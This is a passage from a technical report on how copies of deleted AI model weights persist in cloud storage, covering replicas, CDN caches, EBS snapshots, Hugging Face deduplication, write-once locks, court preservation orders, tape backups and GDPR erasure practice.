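If the developer had turned on delete marker replication, the plain delete would have hidden the file in all three buckets. Ordinary downloads would have failed, but all three terabytes would have remained in storage. The versioned delete would still have removed only the Frankfurt copy.

After the developer closes the account, AWS allows 90 days to reopen it and then deletes its content. Until then, the developer can sign in only to view bills and settings or contact support, so they can't delete the Irish copy without reopening the account. Deleting every version in both buckets before closing the account would be quicker.

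Partners with their own replicas lose nothing when the developer's AWS account closes. For partners who rely on access to the developer's buckets, AWS says requests should fail once the account closes and can work again if it reopens.

According to AWS's *Changing the replica owner*, the owner of the original also owns the replica by default, even in someone else's bucket. The two companies can change this to give the partner full control of the Oregon copy, as they did in the example. If they hadn't, account A would own a file inside account B's bucket. AWS promises to delete the content "in" a closed account, so it is unclear what would happen to that file.

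Deleting the weights from all three buckets requires removing every version in each, and only the partner can do that in Oregon. The developer can truthfully report that it has deleted everything in its own account while the partner still has a complete copy of the model.

### Caches and content delivery networks

Some copies, such as caches, don't appear in any bucket. A cache is a temporary copy that a system keeps close to its users to answer them faster. A content delivery network (CDN) is a set of caches in many places, often run by a separate company.

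Caches work like replicas outside the main index. When a Facebook user opened a photograph, the request went to the CDN first. If the CDN had a copy, it returned the picture without checking whether the file still existed in the storage system. A cached copy can therefore remain after the original is deleted, until the copy expires, the cache removes it to free space, or someone orders its removal.

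Destroying the encryption key doesn't make cached copies unreadable. In f4, the routing layer decrypted each file before sending it towards the user, so the caches held readable pictures. The caches could also hold several versions of one photograph, because another layer resized and cropped pictures on the way out.

Tests of social networks around 2010 showed that such copies could last for weeks. In 2009, Joseph Bonneau and colleagues at the University of Cambridge uploaded photographs to 16 websites, noted the direct web address of each image, and then deleted the photographs. When they tried the addresses 30 days later, seven of the sites still returned the pictures. The photographs had disappeared from the sites themselves, so an ordinary user would have thought they were gone.

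Jacqui Cheng, a journalist at Ars Technica, followed the same question at Facebook for several years. In February 2012 she reported that photographs deleted more than three years earlier were still available through their direct links. Facebook told her that its older systems had not always removed images from its CDNs in a reasonable time. By August that year she had found that newly deleted photographs did become unavailable.

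Facebook's design, as Muralidhar and colleagues described it two years later, explains the gap. One database recorded which photos belonged to which user and supplied the information needed to build each photo's address. The photos themselves were in the storage system and the caches. Removing a photo's database entry made the photo disappear from the user's page, but anyone who had saved its address could still request it from the CDN.

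In the tests, a working link proved that a copy of the picture survived, but a dead link showed only that the picture could no longer be reached through that link. When a user deleted a photograph from Haystack, for example, the software recorded the deletion and refused further requests for the picture, but the picture stayed in a data file of up to about 100 GB until the system next compacted that file.

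## Snapshots, shared blocks and locks against deletion

Compaction and garbage collection don't remove data that is in a snapshot, because the storage system counts it as still in use. The data remains until someone deletes every snapshot that refers to it, and a lock or a court order can prevent those snapshots from being deleted.

### How snapshots share blocks

Amazon's Elastic Block Store (EBS) provides virtual disks for the machines customers rent. A team that stores finished weights in a bucket may also have working copies on several of these disks. The first snapshot of a disk copies every block that contains written data. According to AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work*, each later snapshot copies only the blocks written since the previous one and refers to earlier snapshots for the rest.

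AWS gives the size of a snapshot block as 512 KiB, so a disk of 1,000 blocks holds 500 MiB. Suppose such a disk is full, and the weights of a small model take up 200 of its blocks. The owner takes snapshot A and then deletes the weights file. New files overwrite 100 of its 200 blocks, and the owner takes snapshot B. Later the owner deletes A, then B.

| Event | Blocks stored for the snapshots | Blocks of weights among them |
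|---|---|---|
| Owner takes snapshot A | 1,000 | 200 |
| Owner deletes the weights file from the disk | 1,000 | 200 |
| New files overwrite 100 blocks and owner takes snapshot B | 1,100 | 200 |
| Owner deletes snapshot A | 1,000 | 100 |
| Owner deletes snapshot B | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the file changes only the live disk, so it frees none of the snapshot's blocks. Snapshot A has its own list of blocks, which still includes all 200 that contain weights.

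When the owner deletes snapshot A, EBS frees the 100 blocks whose contents new files have since replaced on the disk. Snapshot B refers to the other 900, so EBS keeps them and charges them to B. A hundred of those 900 blocks contain half of the deleted weights. The owner deleted the file before taking B, but the disk's file system only marked these blocks as free, and EBS copies blocks rather than files.

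AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot* gives the general rule that EBS removes data only after the customer has deleted every snapshot that refers to it. Deleting the disk has no effect on its snapshots. If a customer deletes a one-terabyte snapshot and the storage charge barely falls, other snapshots probably still use most of its blocks.

Those other snapshots may come from a different disk. If an engineer creates a second disk from snapshot A, the first snapshot of the second disk copies only the blocks that have changed and refers to A's blocks for the rest. An owner who deletes every snapshot of the original disk can therefore leave the weights in snapshots of a disk that another team uses under another name.

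EBS shares blocks in this way only if both disks have the same owner and the same encryption key. Otherwise it makes a full copy. It also makes a full copy when a customer moves a snapshot to the archive tier. A full copy doesn't depend on any other snapshot, so the owner has to find and delete it separately.

An ordinary delete command doesn't always remove a snapshot. If a machine image (a template for starting new machines) uses the snapshot, the customer must deregister the image first. If AWS Backup, Amazon's central backup service, manages the snapshot, the customer must delete it there. If a Recycle Bin rule in the account covers the snapshot, EBS moves the deleted snapshot to the bin and keeps it for the period set in the rule, much like soft deletion in a bucket.

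Customers can also share a snapshot with other accounts, which can copy it or build disks from it until the owner deletes it. AWS's *Modify Amazon EBS snapshots* explains that the other account pays for anything it creates this way, so the copy won't appear on the owner's bill. The owner also can't delete that copy.

### Deleted files in public machine images

Some customers make their snapshots and machine images public, which has let outsiders test whether deleted files survive in them. Alestic's blog post *Hidden Dangers in Creating Public EBS Snapshots on EC2* (2009) offered a $100 gift certificate to the first reader to recover it from a public snapshot. The blogger had saved the certificate to a disk, deleted the file and then published a snapshot of the disk, having already tested the recovery successfully.

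Balduzzi, Zaddach and colleagues measured the problem across Amazon's public catalogue of machine images in *A Security Analysis of Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud Service* (2012). Between November 2010 and May 2011, their program started and examined 5,303 images. To look for deleted files, they ran extundelete, a standard recovery tool, on 1,100 Linux images picked at random from four regions.

They recovered 28.3 GB of files from 98% of the images, with between six and more than 40,000 files per image. To protect the owners' privacy, the researchers didn't open the files, but they used a program that recognises file types to count 293 Amazon certificates and access keys and 232 private keys for logging in to other machines. They also recovered 8,996 deleted files from an official image published by Amazon.

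The deleted files survived in customers' images because three of Amazon's four methods for making images copied the disk block by block, including free blocks that still held old data. Only the fourth method, which copied file by file, left the deleted files out.

The team reported this to Amazon in June 2011. By the time they wrote the paper, Amazon had checked every public image they had recovered data from, had begun checking the rest, and was working on a way to prevent such recovery. After an earlier warning about passwords and keys in public images, Amazon had contacted the affected customers, made images private if it couldn't reach their owners quickly, and published a guide to sharing images safely.

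The 98% figure describes images from 15 years ago, and there doesn't appear to be a newer test of the same kind. Duo's *Beyond S3*, an undated survey by a security company, counted 116,386 public EBS snapshots from 3,213 accounts but didn't look for deleted files in them. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (2023) looked for passwords and keys in 1,388,414 layers of container images, which package software for other people to run. These images can also preserve deleted files, because a file that a developer adds in one layer and deletes in the next remains in the earlier layer.

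An engineer could still make the 2011 mistake by deleting weights from a machine and then saving its disk as a template. Small files such as keys are the most likely to survive whole. A terabyte of weights will probably lose some blocks once the disk is in use again, but most of the model may remain.

### Chunks that several owners share

EBS shares blocks only between snapshots with the same owner. Some other services store identical pieces of data once for all their customers, a technique called deduplication. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, uses it for model weights.

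A Hugging Face repository contains only a small pointer file for each large file. According to Hugging Face's *Xet*, the data is kept in remote storage such as Amazon S3, managed by a system called Xet. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* reports that 500,000 repositories holding 20 petabytes moved to this system within six months in 2025.

Xet cuts each file into chunks of about 64 KB. If it cut at fixed positions, inserting one byte near the start of a file would shift every later chunk, and none would match the stored ones. It therefore chooses the cuts from the content. Denis (2026), in *XET*, a draft technical standard for the system, gives the calculation. The software reads the file one byte at a time and, for each byte b, updates a running number h:

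h ← (2h + T[b]) mod 2⁶⁴

T is a fixed table of 256 numbers. The software ends the chunk when the first 16 of h's 64 binary digits are all zero, which happens by chance about once in 65,536 bytes. It also enforces a minimum chunk size of 8 KB and a maximum of 128 KB. Each step doubles h, so a byte stops affecting h after 64 steps and the test depends only on the last 64 bytes. As a result, two files that contain the same long stretch of data are usually cut at the same places within it.

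Xet names each chunk by its hash, a 32-byte fingerprint computed from the contents, and packs chunks into containers of up to 64 MB. A file's record lists the chunks to join and the containers that hold them. If an upload includes a chunk that Xet already stores, the record can point to the existing copy. Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* describes searching for matches across all users and repositories, and gives model checkpoints that share layers as a typical case.

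Suppose repository P contains a one-terabyte model, stored as about 15 million chunks. Another developer retrains only the last tenth of the model and uploads the result to repository Q. If Xet finds every matching chunk, it stores 1.1 TB in total instead of 2 TB. When P's owner deletes P, only 100 GB loses its last reference. Xet has to keep the other 900 GB because Q still references it, and anyone with access to Q can read that part of the original model.

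Most retraining changes nearly every number in a model, so the two versions would share few chunks. They share many when developers freeze parts of the model, leaving them unchanged during training. Hugging Face (2026) used successive checkpoints of partly frozen models as an example when it launched a storage service for training files.

An exact copy shares all its stored data with the original. According to Hugging Face's *Deduplication*, copying files between repositories on the company's servers is instant because it transfers only the hashes. If a colleague has copied a terabyte of weights to another repository this way, deleting the original frees none of the data.

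The same weights can also be stored twice despite deduplication. The uploading software searches the whole store only for the first chunk of each file and about one in 1,024 of the rest, and it sometimes stores a duplicate deliberately to keep a file's chunks together. Freeing one set of chunks then leaves the duplicates in place.

Deleting a file from a Hugging Face repository takes some care even when no one else uses its chunks. Hugging Face's *Storage limits* warns that deleting only the pointer frees no space. The owner has to delete the large file itself from a list in the repository's settings, or compress the repository's history into a single entry. Pull requests, which are proposals to change a repository, have their own references, so a file can remain in the history of an old, unrelated pull request until the owner deletes that reference too.

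Hugging Face updates the customer's storage quota within 36 hours of compressing the history, but a lower quota doesn't show that Hugging Face has erased the data. Its deduplication documentation explains how chunks enter the store but gives no deadline for erasing unused ones. One chunk still in use might also delay the erasure of unused chunks in the same container. The containers are in Amazon S3, according to Hugging Face's *Xet is on the Hub* (2025), so the data must also go through Amazon's deletion process.

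Deduplication also makes cryptographic erasure harder. If each customer encrypted files with a separate key before uploading them, identical chunks would be encrypted differently and the service couldn't match them. If customers instead share one chunk encrypted with one key, destroying the key makes the chunk unreadable for all of them.

Access rules don't separate the chunks either. A public repository and a restricted one can share the same chunk, and the service checks permission for the whole file. Denis suggests leaving the chunks of highly sensitive content out of the shared index. A developer who may later have to destroy a model has a similar reason to store it where nobody else's files can use its chunks.

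Denis also warns that a query to the index reveals whether a chunk exists somewhere in the system, though not in which repository. This is a privacy risk, but it could also help a developer who kept the hashes of deleted weights find a surviving copy.

### Locks that the owner can't remove

A write-once lock prevents anyone, including the data's owner, from deleting a copy before a set date. Financial firms use these locks to meet record-keeping rules, and other companies use them to protect backups from ransomware.

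Amazon's equivalent for buckets, S3 Object Lock, applies to individual versions of a file. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can remove the lock or delete the version. In compliance mode, nobody can do either until the lock expires, including the root user, who normally has full control of the account. Users can extend a compliance lock but not shorten it.

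Customers can set a default lock for everything they put in a bucket. A training program that saves one checkpoint a day to a bucket with a one-year compliance lock would eventually accumulate 365 checkpoints that nobody at the company could delete.

A plain delete does not show this, because S3 adds a delete marker and reports success. Only a delete that specifies the version fails, with an "Access Denied" error.

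Customers who don't know when a lock should end can use an event hold, and S3 starts counting the lock's duration when someone releases the hold. If the duration is one year and someone releases the hold on 1 January 2027, the version stays locked until 1 January 2028. If nobody releases the hold, the version stays locked indefinitely.

AWS Backup Vault Lock protects backups stored in a container called a vault. In compliance mode, the customer can still remove the lock during an initial grace period of at least three days. After that, AWS says, neither the customer nor AWS can change or delete the lock while the vault contains backups. Backups with a retention period of "Always" then stay forever.

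The vault lock doesn't stop people from copying the data. Users can still share locked EBS snapshots with other accounts through a different Amazon service, unless an administrator blocks that separately. An employee could therefore give away model weights that the company is unable to delete.

Azure customers can lock data for between one day and 146,000 days (400 years). The policy starts out unlocked so that they can test it. Once they lock it, they can extend the period but not shorten it. If the policy covers a whole container, Azure's equivalent of a bucket, they can extend the period at most five times.

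| Lock | Who can end it early |
|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock, governance mode | Users with a special permission |
| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | Nobody, unless the customer closes the account |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock, governance mode | Users with sufficient permissions |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock, compliance mode | The customer during the grace period, then nobody unless the customer closes the account |
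| Azure retention policy, unlocked | Users with permission to change the policy |
| Azure retention policy, locked | Nobody |
| Legal hold on S3 or Azure | Users with permission to remove the hold |

If a customer closes an AWS account, AWS deletes the contents of its backup vaults after the usual 90 days, even if the vaults are locked. The customer also loses everything else in the account, so a developer would lose less by keeping each model in its own account.

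Azure blocks the deletion of a storage account that contains a locked policy. A moderator on Microsoft Q&A (2026) told a customer who got this error to remove the protection first, but a time-based policy can't be removed once it is locked. In practice, the customer has to wait for the lock to expire, delete the files and then delete the empty container. A lock doesn't guarantee that data will survive, because Microsoft applies the ordinary data retention terms of the contract if the customer stops paying.

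If the customer controls the only encryption key to a locked file, they can use cryptographic erasure to make the file unreadable without waiting for the lock to expire, because a storage lock protects the encrypted data and not the key.

An insider could also use a lock to prevent a model from being deleted. On S3, an employee with permission to set retention periods could put a compliance lock on the weights for several decades. The company could then delete the locked file only by closing the account. Administrators can reduce this risk by setting a maximum retention period for the bucket.

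### Court orders to keep data

Legal holds on S3 and Azure let a customer preserve files for a lawsuit without knowing when it will end. A court can also order a company to keep data that it would normally delete, as happened to OpenAI.

In a copyright infringement suit brought by The New York Times and other news publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep and set aside all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The order dates from 13 May 2025 and covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025). It didn't affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, since OpenAI had never stored their data.

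OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused within days. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he reasoned that some users might want to delete their chats because they were using the model to infringe copyright.

The publishers and OpenAI later agreed to end the continuing duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

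Ending the order therefore didn't erase the copies made under it. If someone in the United States deleted a ChatGPT conversation in June 2025, OpenAI could still have the log in a separate table long after the usual 30 days. A provider's stated deletion period is reliable only if no court has ordered the provider to keep the data.

The order covered chat logs, not models, and it is unclear whether any court has required a developer to preserve a model's weights. The October agreement left in place the parties' duties under Rule 37(e), the federal rule on the loss of electronic evidence. Weights are electronic files, and in a dispute over what a model learned from copyrighted articles, either side might want an expert to test the model. If a judge ordered a developer to keep the weights for that purpose, the developer couldn't carry out an earlier promise to destroy them until the court lifted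 the order.

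## Backups and tape archives

Backups routinely preserve data that a company has deleted elsewhere, because companies make them to recover deleted data. A court order can also make a company keep data that it would otherwise delete.

Replicas can't do this job. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter from the company's guide to running large systems, warns that a mistaken delete will probably reach all of them before anyone can isolate the problem. The delete doesn't reach a backup, but nothing in the backup distinguishes files deleted by accident from files the owner deleted on purpose, so it keeps both.

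Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries and found that most of the losses users noticed came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. In the hardest cases, engineers discovered the damage weeks or months after releasing the faulty software. Recovering from a mistake that nobody notices for two months requires a copy more than two months old. Engineers therefore have to keep backups long enough to cover such delays, which means an owner who wants a file gone has to wait longer.

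Google distinguishes backups from archives. Engineers must be able to load a backup into a running application quickly, whereas an archive is for auditors and lawyers and can take a week to retrieve. In Google's example, a company moves its financial records to off-site storage every month and keeps them for seven years. A developer trying to erase a model could easily overlook an archive because it is old and rarely used.

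### Full backups, incremental backups and rotation

A full backup copies everything, while an incremental backup copies only what has changed since the previous backup, which is much quicker. To restore the data, engineers load the last full backup and then apply each later incremental backup in order.

Suppose a company makes a full backup every Sunday night and an incremental one on each of the other six nights. On Monday an engineer uploads a one-terabyte file of weights, and on Thursday she deletes it. Monday night's backup contains the whole file. Tuesday's and Wednesday's don't, because the file hasn't changed, and Thursday's backup records only that the file is gone. Someone who searched the backups from Tuesday onwards would find no weights. But the company can't discard Monday's backup yet, which it needs to restore its data as it stood later that week.

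Long chains of incremental backups are fragile. Google gives the example of a company that made a full backup three years ago and an incremental one every day since. To do a full restore, the company would have to work through more than 1,000 backups, any of which might fail. Making full backups regularly keeps the chains short and lets the company retire old backups.

Companies usually keep a few backups for a long time and the rest only briefly, which costs less than keeping every daily backup for months. Google Cloud backs up its systems on daily, weekly and monthly cycles, but doesn't say how long it keeps each kind. Suppose a provider makes a full backup every night and keeps most of them for seven days, but keeps Sunday backups for four weeks and the backup from the first of each month for six months. A developer uploads a file of weights on 10 March and deletes it on the morning of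 Friday 10 April.

| Backup | Last one that contains the weights | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Thursday 9 April | 16 April |
| Weekly | Sunday 5 April | 3 May |
| Monthly | 1 April | 1 October |

The weights therefore remain in a backup for 174 days after the developer deletes them. If the developer had deleted them ten days earlier, on 31 March, no monthly backup would have included them. The last copy would have been in the weekly backup of 29 March, which expires on 26 April.

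Training software may replace a checkpoint after a few days, so most checkpoints would miss the monthly backup. But if a checkpoint was in storage when the backup ran on the night of the first, the provider would keep a copy for six months.

Expiry doesn't erase a backup immediately. When Google Cloud retires one, it marks the space as available and overwrites it with later backups.

### Many customers in one backup

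Google Cloud says its backups typically hold customer data in large snapshots of whole systems, which it keeps for fixed periods. Google makes them for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, when it might have to rebuild entire systems, so it has little reason to give each customer a separate backup.

To remove one customer's file early, a provider would have to find it in every daily, weekly and monthly backup, rewrite each one, and check that everyone else's data was still intact. A mistake could ruin the backup for other customers. It is safer to stop copying the file into new backups and let the old ones expire whole. Google allows up to 180 days for the whole deletion process, although cryptographic erasure can take effect sooner.

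A backup may itself have copies. Google's engineers would ideally replicate every backup, so that a failed disk or a closed data centre doesn't ruin a recovery. When there is too much data to do this, they recommend spreading successive backups across different sites.

In the talk *Solidifying The Cloud*, Google engineer Blum described the global system Google used to back up its own services. It sent each backup to any suitable site with free capacity, and staff could also move tapes between sites. Users saw none of this, so the people who order a deletion may not know where the backups are. Cloud customers, however, may have contracts that limit where their data can go.

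### Why tape is hard to edit

Many organisations keep backups on magnetic tape, which is cheap and can sit on a shelf without power. The most common format is LTO (Linear Tape-Open), whose cartridges each hold roughly a kilometre of tape.

IBM lists cartridges for LTO-10, the current generation, with capacities of 30 and 40 TB, or up to 75 and 100 TB for data that compresses well. Model weights compress poorly, so the 30 and 40 TB figures are more realistic for them. One 40 TB cartridge, less than an inch thick, could hold 40 different one-terabyte models. Fujifilm planned to start shipping its 40 TB version in January 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Fujifilm to begin shipping 40TB Ultrium tape cartridges in January 2026*).

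A tape drive writes data in sequence. It can add new files at the end, but if it overwrites a file in the middle, it can no longer read what comes after. Removing one file therefore means copying everything else to another cartridge and then erasing or destroying the original. For a one-terabyte model on a full 40 TB cartridge, copying the other 39 TB would take about 27 hours at 400 MB a second, the speed of a current drive.

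Some software, such as the Linear Tape File System, makes a tape look like an ordinary disk, with files and folders that users can delete. But deleting a file only removes it from the index, and the data stays on the tape until someone reformats or overwrites the cartridge.

Future cartridges will hold more unrelated data alongside any one file. StorageReview's *LTO Program Unveils LTO-10 40TB Ultrium Cartridge* reports that the format's developers are aiming for 913 TB per cartridge by LTO-14, four generations after LTO-10.

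Destroying the right cartridge may not be enough either. Blum said Google protected its tapes with a scheme like "RAID 4", which adds tapes of parity data to each group. Engineers can rebuild a broken tape from the rest of its group, and they could rebuild a deliberately shredded one the same way.

The main advantage of tape is its isolation. Google's engineers reason that a bug or an attack that damages disks is unlikely to affect tape drives too. Faulty software and intruders can't reach a cartridge on a shelf, but the owner's delete command can't either, so someone has to fetch the cartridge and load it to erase the data. In *A Revocable Backup System* (1996), Dan Boneh and Richard Lipton proposed encrypting files before backing them up, so that an owner could make every copy unreadable by destroying the key.

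### What providers have disclosed about tape

Google has disclosed the most about its use of tape, though mainly for consumer services. It revealed its tape system in 2011, when it used tapes to restore lost Gmail messages. It has also described keeping Google Music's backups on encrypted tapes, which it stored off site because there was more room there. Google Cloud's description of how it deletes customers' data, last updated in May 2024, doesn't mention tape or specify what storage media its backup systems use.

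Amazon and Microsoft describe their archive storage by its price and retrieval time. A standard retrieval takes up to 12 hours from Amazon's cheapest tier, S3 Glacier Deep Archive, and up to 15 hours from Azure's archive tier, which Microsoft calls "offline". Neither company names the storage medium in its customer documentation. The delays are consistent with tape, but also with disks that the provider keeps switched off.

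It is also unclear whether any of the three providers copies ordinary buckets to tape. A developer who keeps weights in a bucket can find out which backups it has made itself, but not whether the provider has a copy on tape.

### Gmail, 2011

Late on 27 February 2011, Google's engineers learned from an alert that Gmail had lost a significant amount of users' data. Google blamed a bug in an update to its storage software, in a public statement quoted in High Scalability's *Disk Backup for Speed, Tape Backup to Save Your Bacon*. The bug deleted several copies of the affected mail, and 0.02% of Gmail users lost access to their messages. The backup tapes were offline, so the bug couldn't affect them.

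This was Google's first large restoration of live customer data from tape, although its engineers had rehearsed one many times. They recovered more than 99% of the data before their estimated completion time and restored every account within several hours of that time.

Google hasn't published the number of tapes it used. Blum illustrated the scale with an outside estimate of 200,000, which he called "unsubstantiated". A drive of that period read about 120 MB a second and needed about two hours per tape, so 200,000 tapes would take 400,000 drive hours. According to Blum, Google restored the data in less than two days. By his arithmetic, that would have required about 8,000 drives running at once, or roughly 100 tape libraries, the machines that store cartridges and load them into drives.

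The restore probably took far fewer than 200,000 tapes. High Scalability describes that figure as an estimate for backing up all of Gmail, and the bug affected only one user in 5,000. Others thought that even all of Gmail would need far fewer tapes, because Google could compress the mail and store duplicates only once. The length of the incident is also uncertain, since Google's chapter implies that users were without their mail for up to four days.

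### Google Music, 2012

A year later, Google recovered data that its own deletion software had removed by mistake. Google Music stored users' songs online, and Google had promised to remove songs within a reasonable time after users deleted them. As the service grew, engineers redesigned the deletion process to make it faster, but the new version also deleted songs that users wanted to keep.

| Date in 2012 | What happened |
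|---|---|
| 6 February | The new deletion process runs for the first time |
| 6 March | A user reports that some tracks no longer play |
| 8 March | Engineers find that the process has wrongly removed about 600,000 tracks belonging to 21,000 users, and begin the recovery from tape |
| 10 March | 74% of the tracks found on tape are back on disk |
| 11 March | More than 99.95% of the restoration is complete |
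| 13 March | Users can play all 436,223 tracks recovered from tape |

The software deleted songs in stages, working from temporary copies of the data to avoid slowing the service. Later stages could run correctly only after earlier ones had finished. As the data grew, the earlier stages took longer, and sometimes a later stage started too soon and removed the wrong songs. The redesign made this happen more often.

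To restore the songs, the engineers first had to find out which tapes held them. They split the job into 5,475 restore requests, too many to enter by hand, so they wrote a program to submit them. Four hours after the last request, the backup system produced a list of 5,337 tapes. Trucks delivered the tapes within another eight hours, and technicians loaded them by hand because the robots would have been hundreds of times slower.

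An outside company left 1,862 tapes out of the first delivery, more than a third of those on the list, and 17 of the tapes that did arrive were faulty. Google sent for the missing tapes and others with redundant data that could replace the faulty ones. The recovery took just under seven days, including two days when the team had to deal with an unrelated failure.

A similar omission could go unnoticed if a company recalled tapes to destroy them. Google knew that tapes were missing because it couldn't restore the songs on them. To be sure that no tapes were missing, a company deleting a model would have to check every cartridge against its list and know that the list was complete.

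Google says it restored 1.5 petabytes of audio, or about 3.4 GB for each of the 436,223 tracks. That is several hundred times the size of an ordinary song, so most of what the drives read was probably other data stored alongside the missing tracks. This would make sense if Google backed up many users' files together.

The case also indicates that deleted songs remained on tape for at least a month, since some of the tracks had been gone from the live service that long when Google began the recovery. The tapes presumably also held songs that users had deleted on purpose during the same period.

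About 161,000 of the missing tracks, more than a quarter, were not on tape because the faulty process had removed them before Google backed them up. Most were songs that users had bought or received as promotions, and Google replaced them from its music store. Users had uploaded the rest themselves, so Google's servers instructed the software on their devices to send the files again. Google found other copies of most of the 161,000 tracks within days.

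### UniSuper and South Korea's G-Drive

Google restored Gmail and Google Music from copies it had made itself. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, instead relied on backups it had made as a customer when it lost its systems on Google Cloud in May 2024.

Google later explained that its staff had left a setting blank when they created the fund's private cloud a year earlier, which gave it a fixed one-year term. When the term ended, Google's software deleted the private cloud without warning the fund.

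UniSuper had duplicated its systems in two locations to protect against a failure in one, and the deletion removed both copies. But the fund also had backups outside the private cloud. UniSuper and Google said in a joint statement that backups held with another provider had helped with the recovery. Google later added that backups in its own Cloud Storage service, in the same region as the deleted systems, had also survived. Members could not access their accounts for about a week.

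Deleting an entire environment can therefore leave its backups intact, even when the same provider stores them in the same region. UniSuper benefited from this, but a developer who deletes a training environment to destroy a model could unknowingly leave a backup behind.

Some very large data stores have no backup. On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon and destroyed G-Drive, an online store where officials kept their work files. According to Korean press reports, about 125,000 officials used it and it held 858 TB. Officials said it was too large to back up externally.

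Google estimates that one backup program reading 700 petabytes at 300 MB a second would need eight decades, so it divides the work among many machines and copies only what has changed. G-Drive was far smaller, and its contents would fit on 22 of the largest tape cartridges now on sale. A single current drive would take about 25 days to write them, and several drives working together would take less time. Cost or design may therefore have been a bigger obstacle to backing it up than size.

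Some of the files survived elsewhere even without a backup. Staff at one ministry searched their own computers, e-mails and printed documents for copies. The ministry in charge said a separate system held formally approved documents.

An AI developer might likewise decide not to back up a huge training dataset or every checkpoint from a long run. Size is a much weaker reason not to back up the finished weights, since one terabyte of weights fills a fortieth of a 40 TB cartridge and a single drive can write it in about 42 minutes.

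### Backups and the right to erasure

Under the GDPR, people can often require an organisation to erase their personal data "without undue delay". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, announced the results of a study of this right on 18 February 2026.

The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) describes a study in which 32 authorities collected answers from 764 organisations during 2025. Many organisations excluded backups from erasure requests by default, without giving a reason. Half of the responding authorities raised concerns about how organisations deleted personal data from backups.

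Many organisations had no specific procedure and waited for their backups to expire or be overwritten. For some, this happened at set intervals, such as every month, but retention periods varied widely, even within a single organisation. One authority found that some organisations had no fixed periods and deleted data in stages over a long time, which made it hard to judge whether they had acted without undue delay. Others deleted data by hand, and some had trouble deleting it from older systems or large cloud services.

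The study can't establish how common these failings are. It gives no percentage for backups, and the authorities chose which organisations to approach. Fewer than a tenth of the 7,943 organisations they contacted replied, and more than half of the replies came from public bodies. Organisations with poor deletion practices may also have been less willing to answer a regulator, so the results may understate the problem.

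The German authorities described the most serious failings in the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026). They describe organisations that never delete personal data from backups and have no way to stop deleted data from returning when they restore one. Some organisations didn't know that preventing this requires recording each deletion and repeating it after restoring a backup. Others struggled to prove that data they had deleted from their systems could not be recovered.

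Restoring a backup could also bring back a deleted model. Suppose a developer deletes a model in June, loses its storage system in July, and restores a backup from May. The deleted weights are then back on the live system, and their return may go unnoticed unless someone kept a record of the deletion and checks it after the restoration.

The EDPB accepts that altering a backup isn't always advisable, because an organisation may need it intact after an attack. In that case, the organisation is expected to keep track of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, to any system it restores. The EDPB also recommends following established standards for erasing data, verifying the erasure and being able to demonstrate it. It doesn't explain how to demonstrate the erasure of data from a backup that the organisation has left unchanged.

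The study also describes methods for organisations that don't want to wait. Some replace the personal data in a backup with random characters, which removes the data without changing the backup's structure. Another uses a tool that extracts a person's data from all its systems once a set period ends, moves it to a separate system that employees can't use, and erases it a month later. Replacing data with random characters suits a backup on disk, but on tape it would require rewriting the cartridge.

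### How long regulators let backups wait

The EDPB said it may issue guidance on what "without undue delay" means for backups. In the meantime, regulators have taken different positions.

*Right to erasure*, guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), allows data to remain in a backup until the organisation overwrites it. The organisation must put the data "beyond use", which means not using it for any other purpose and replacing the backup on an established schedule. It must also tell people clearly what will happen to their data in backups.

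Danish practice is stricter where the technology allows. NJORD Law Firm's *Sletning af persondata* advises organisations to delete individual records from a backup if they can without damaging the rest. If they can't, it advises them to note which records to delete and take account of this if they restore the backup. The firm says the Danish regulator has confirmed this approach.

The Dutch regulator has acknowledged that deleting one person's data from a backup isn't always technically possible. *Data deletion from backups*, a summary by the Polish data protection firm ODO 24, gives LTO tape as an example. ODO 24 considers the French regulator more lenient still, because it asks organisations to delete the data from their live systems first and then inform the person. According to *We All Know About GDPR's Right to Erasure*, an article by the American law firm Hall Booth Smith, the French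 regulator doesn't require organisations to delete backups in response to an erasure request.

California regulations, quoted in BCLP's *When honoring a right to be forgotten request*, let a business delay deleting data from a backup until it restores the backup to an active system or next uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose. Under this wording, a business that never restored the backup or used it for those purposes could apparently keep the data indefinitely.

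These rules depend on organisations keeping a promise to leave the backup alone. That may be enough for most personal data, because an old, unused customer record is unlikely to do much harm. But a promise not to restore a model's weights would not stop a thief who obtained the backup, and it would do little to reassure a rival who already doubted the developer's word.

The Danish regulator treats data that is only waiting for a disk to overwrite it as deleted, because nobody can retrieve it by reasonable means. NJORD Law Firm adds that what counts as reasonable depends on the data's value, since people will try harder to recover valuable data. On that reasoning, leaving a frontier model's weights to expire with an old backup might not count as deletion, even though doing the same with a customer list could.

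## How long providers say deletion takes

Customers can't watch a provider's backups expire, so anyone who leaves a model's weights to expire with them has to rely on the periods the provider publishes. Only some of these periods are binding. Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, which forms part of its cloud contracts, commits it to deleting data within 180 days. Google also publishes two shorter periods that don't bind it. It aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours of a request, and it says clearing its active systems, the ones in daily use, usually takes about two months.

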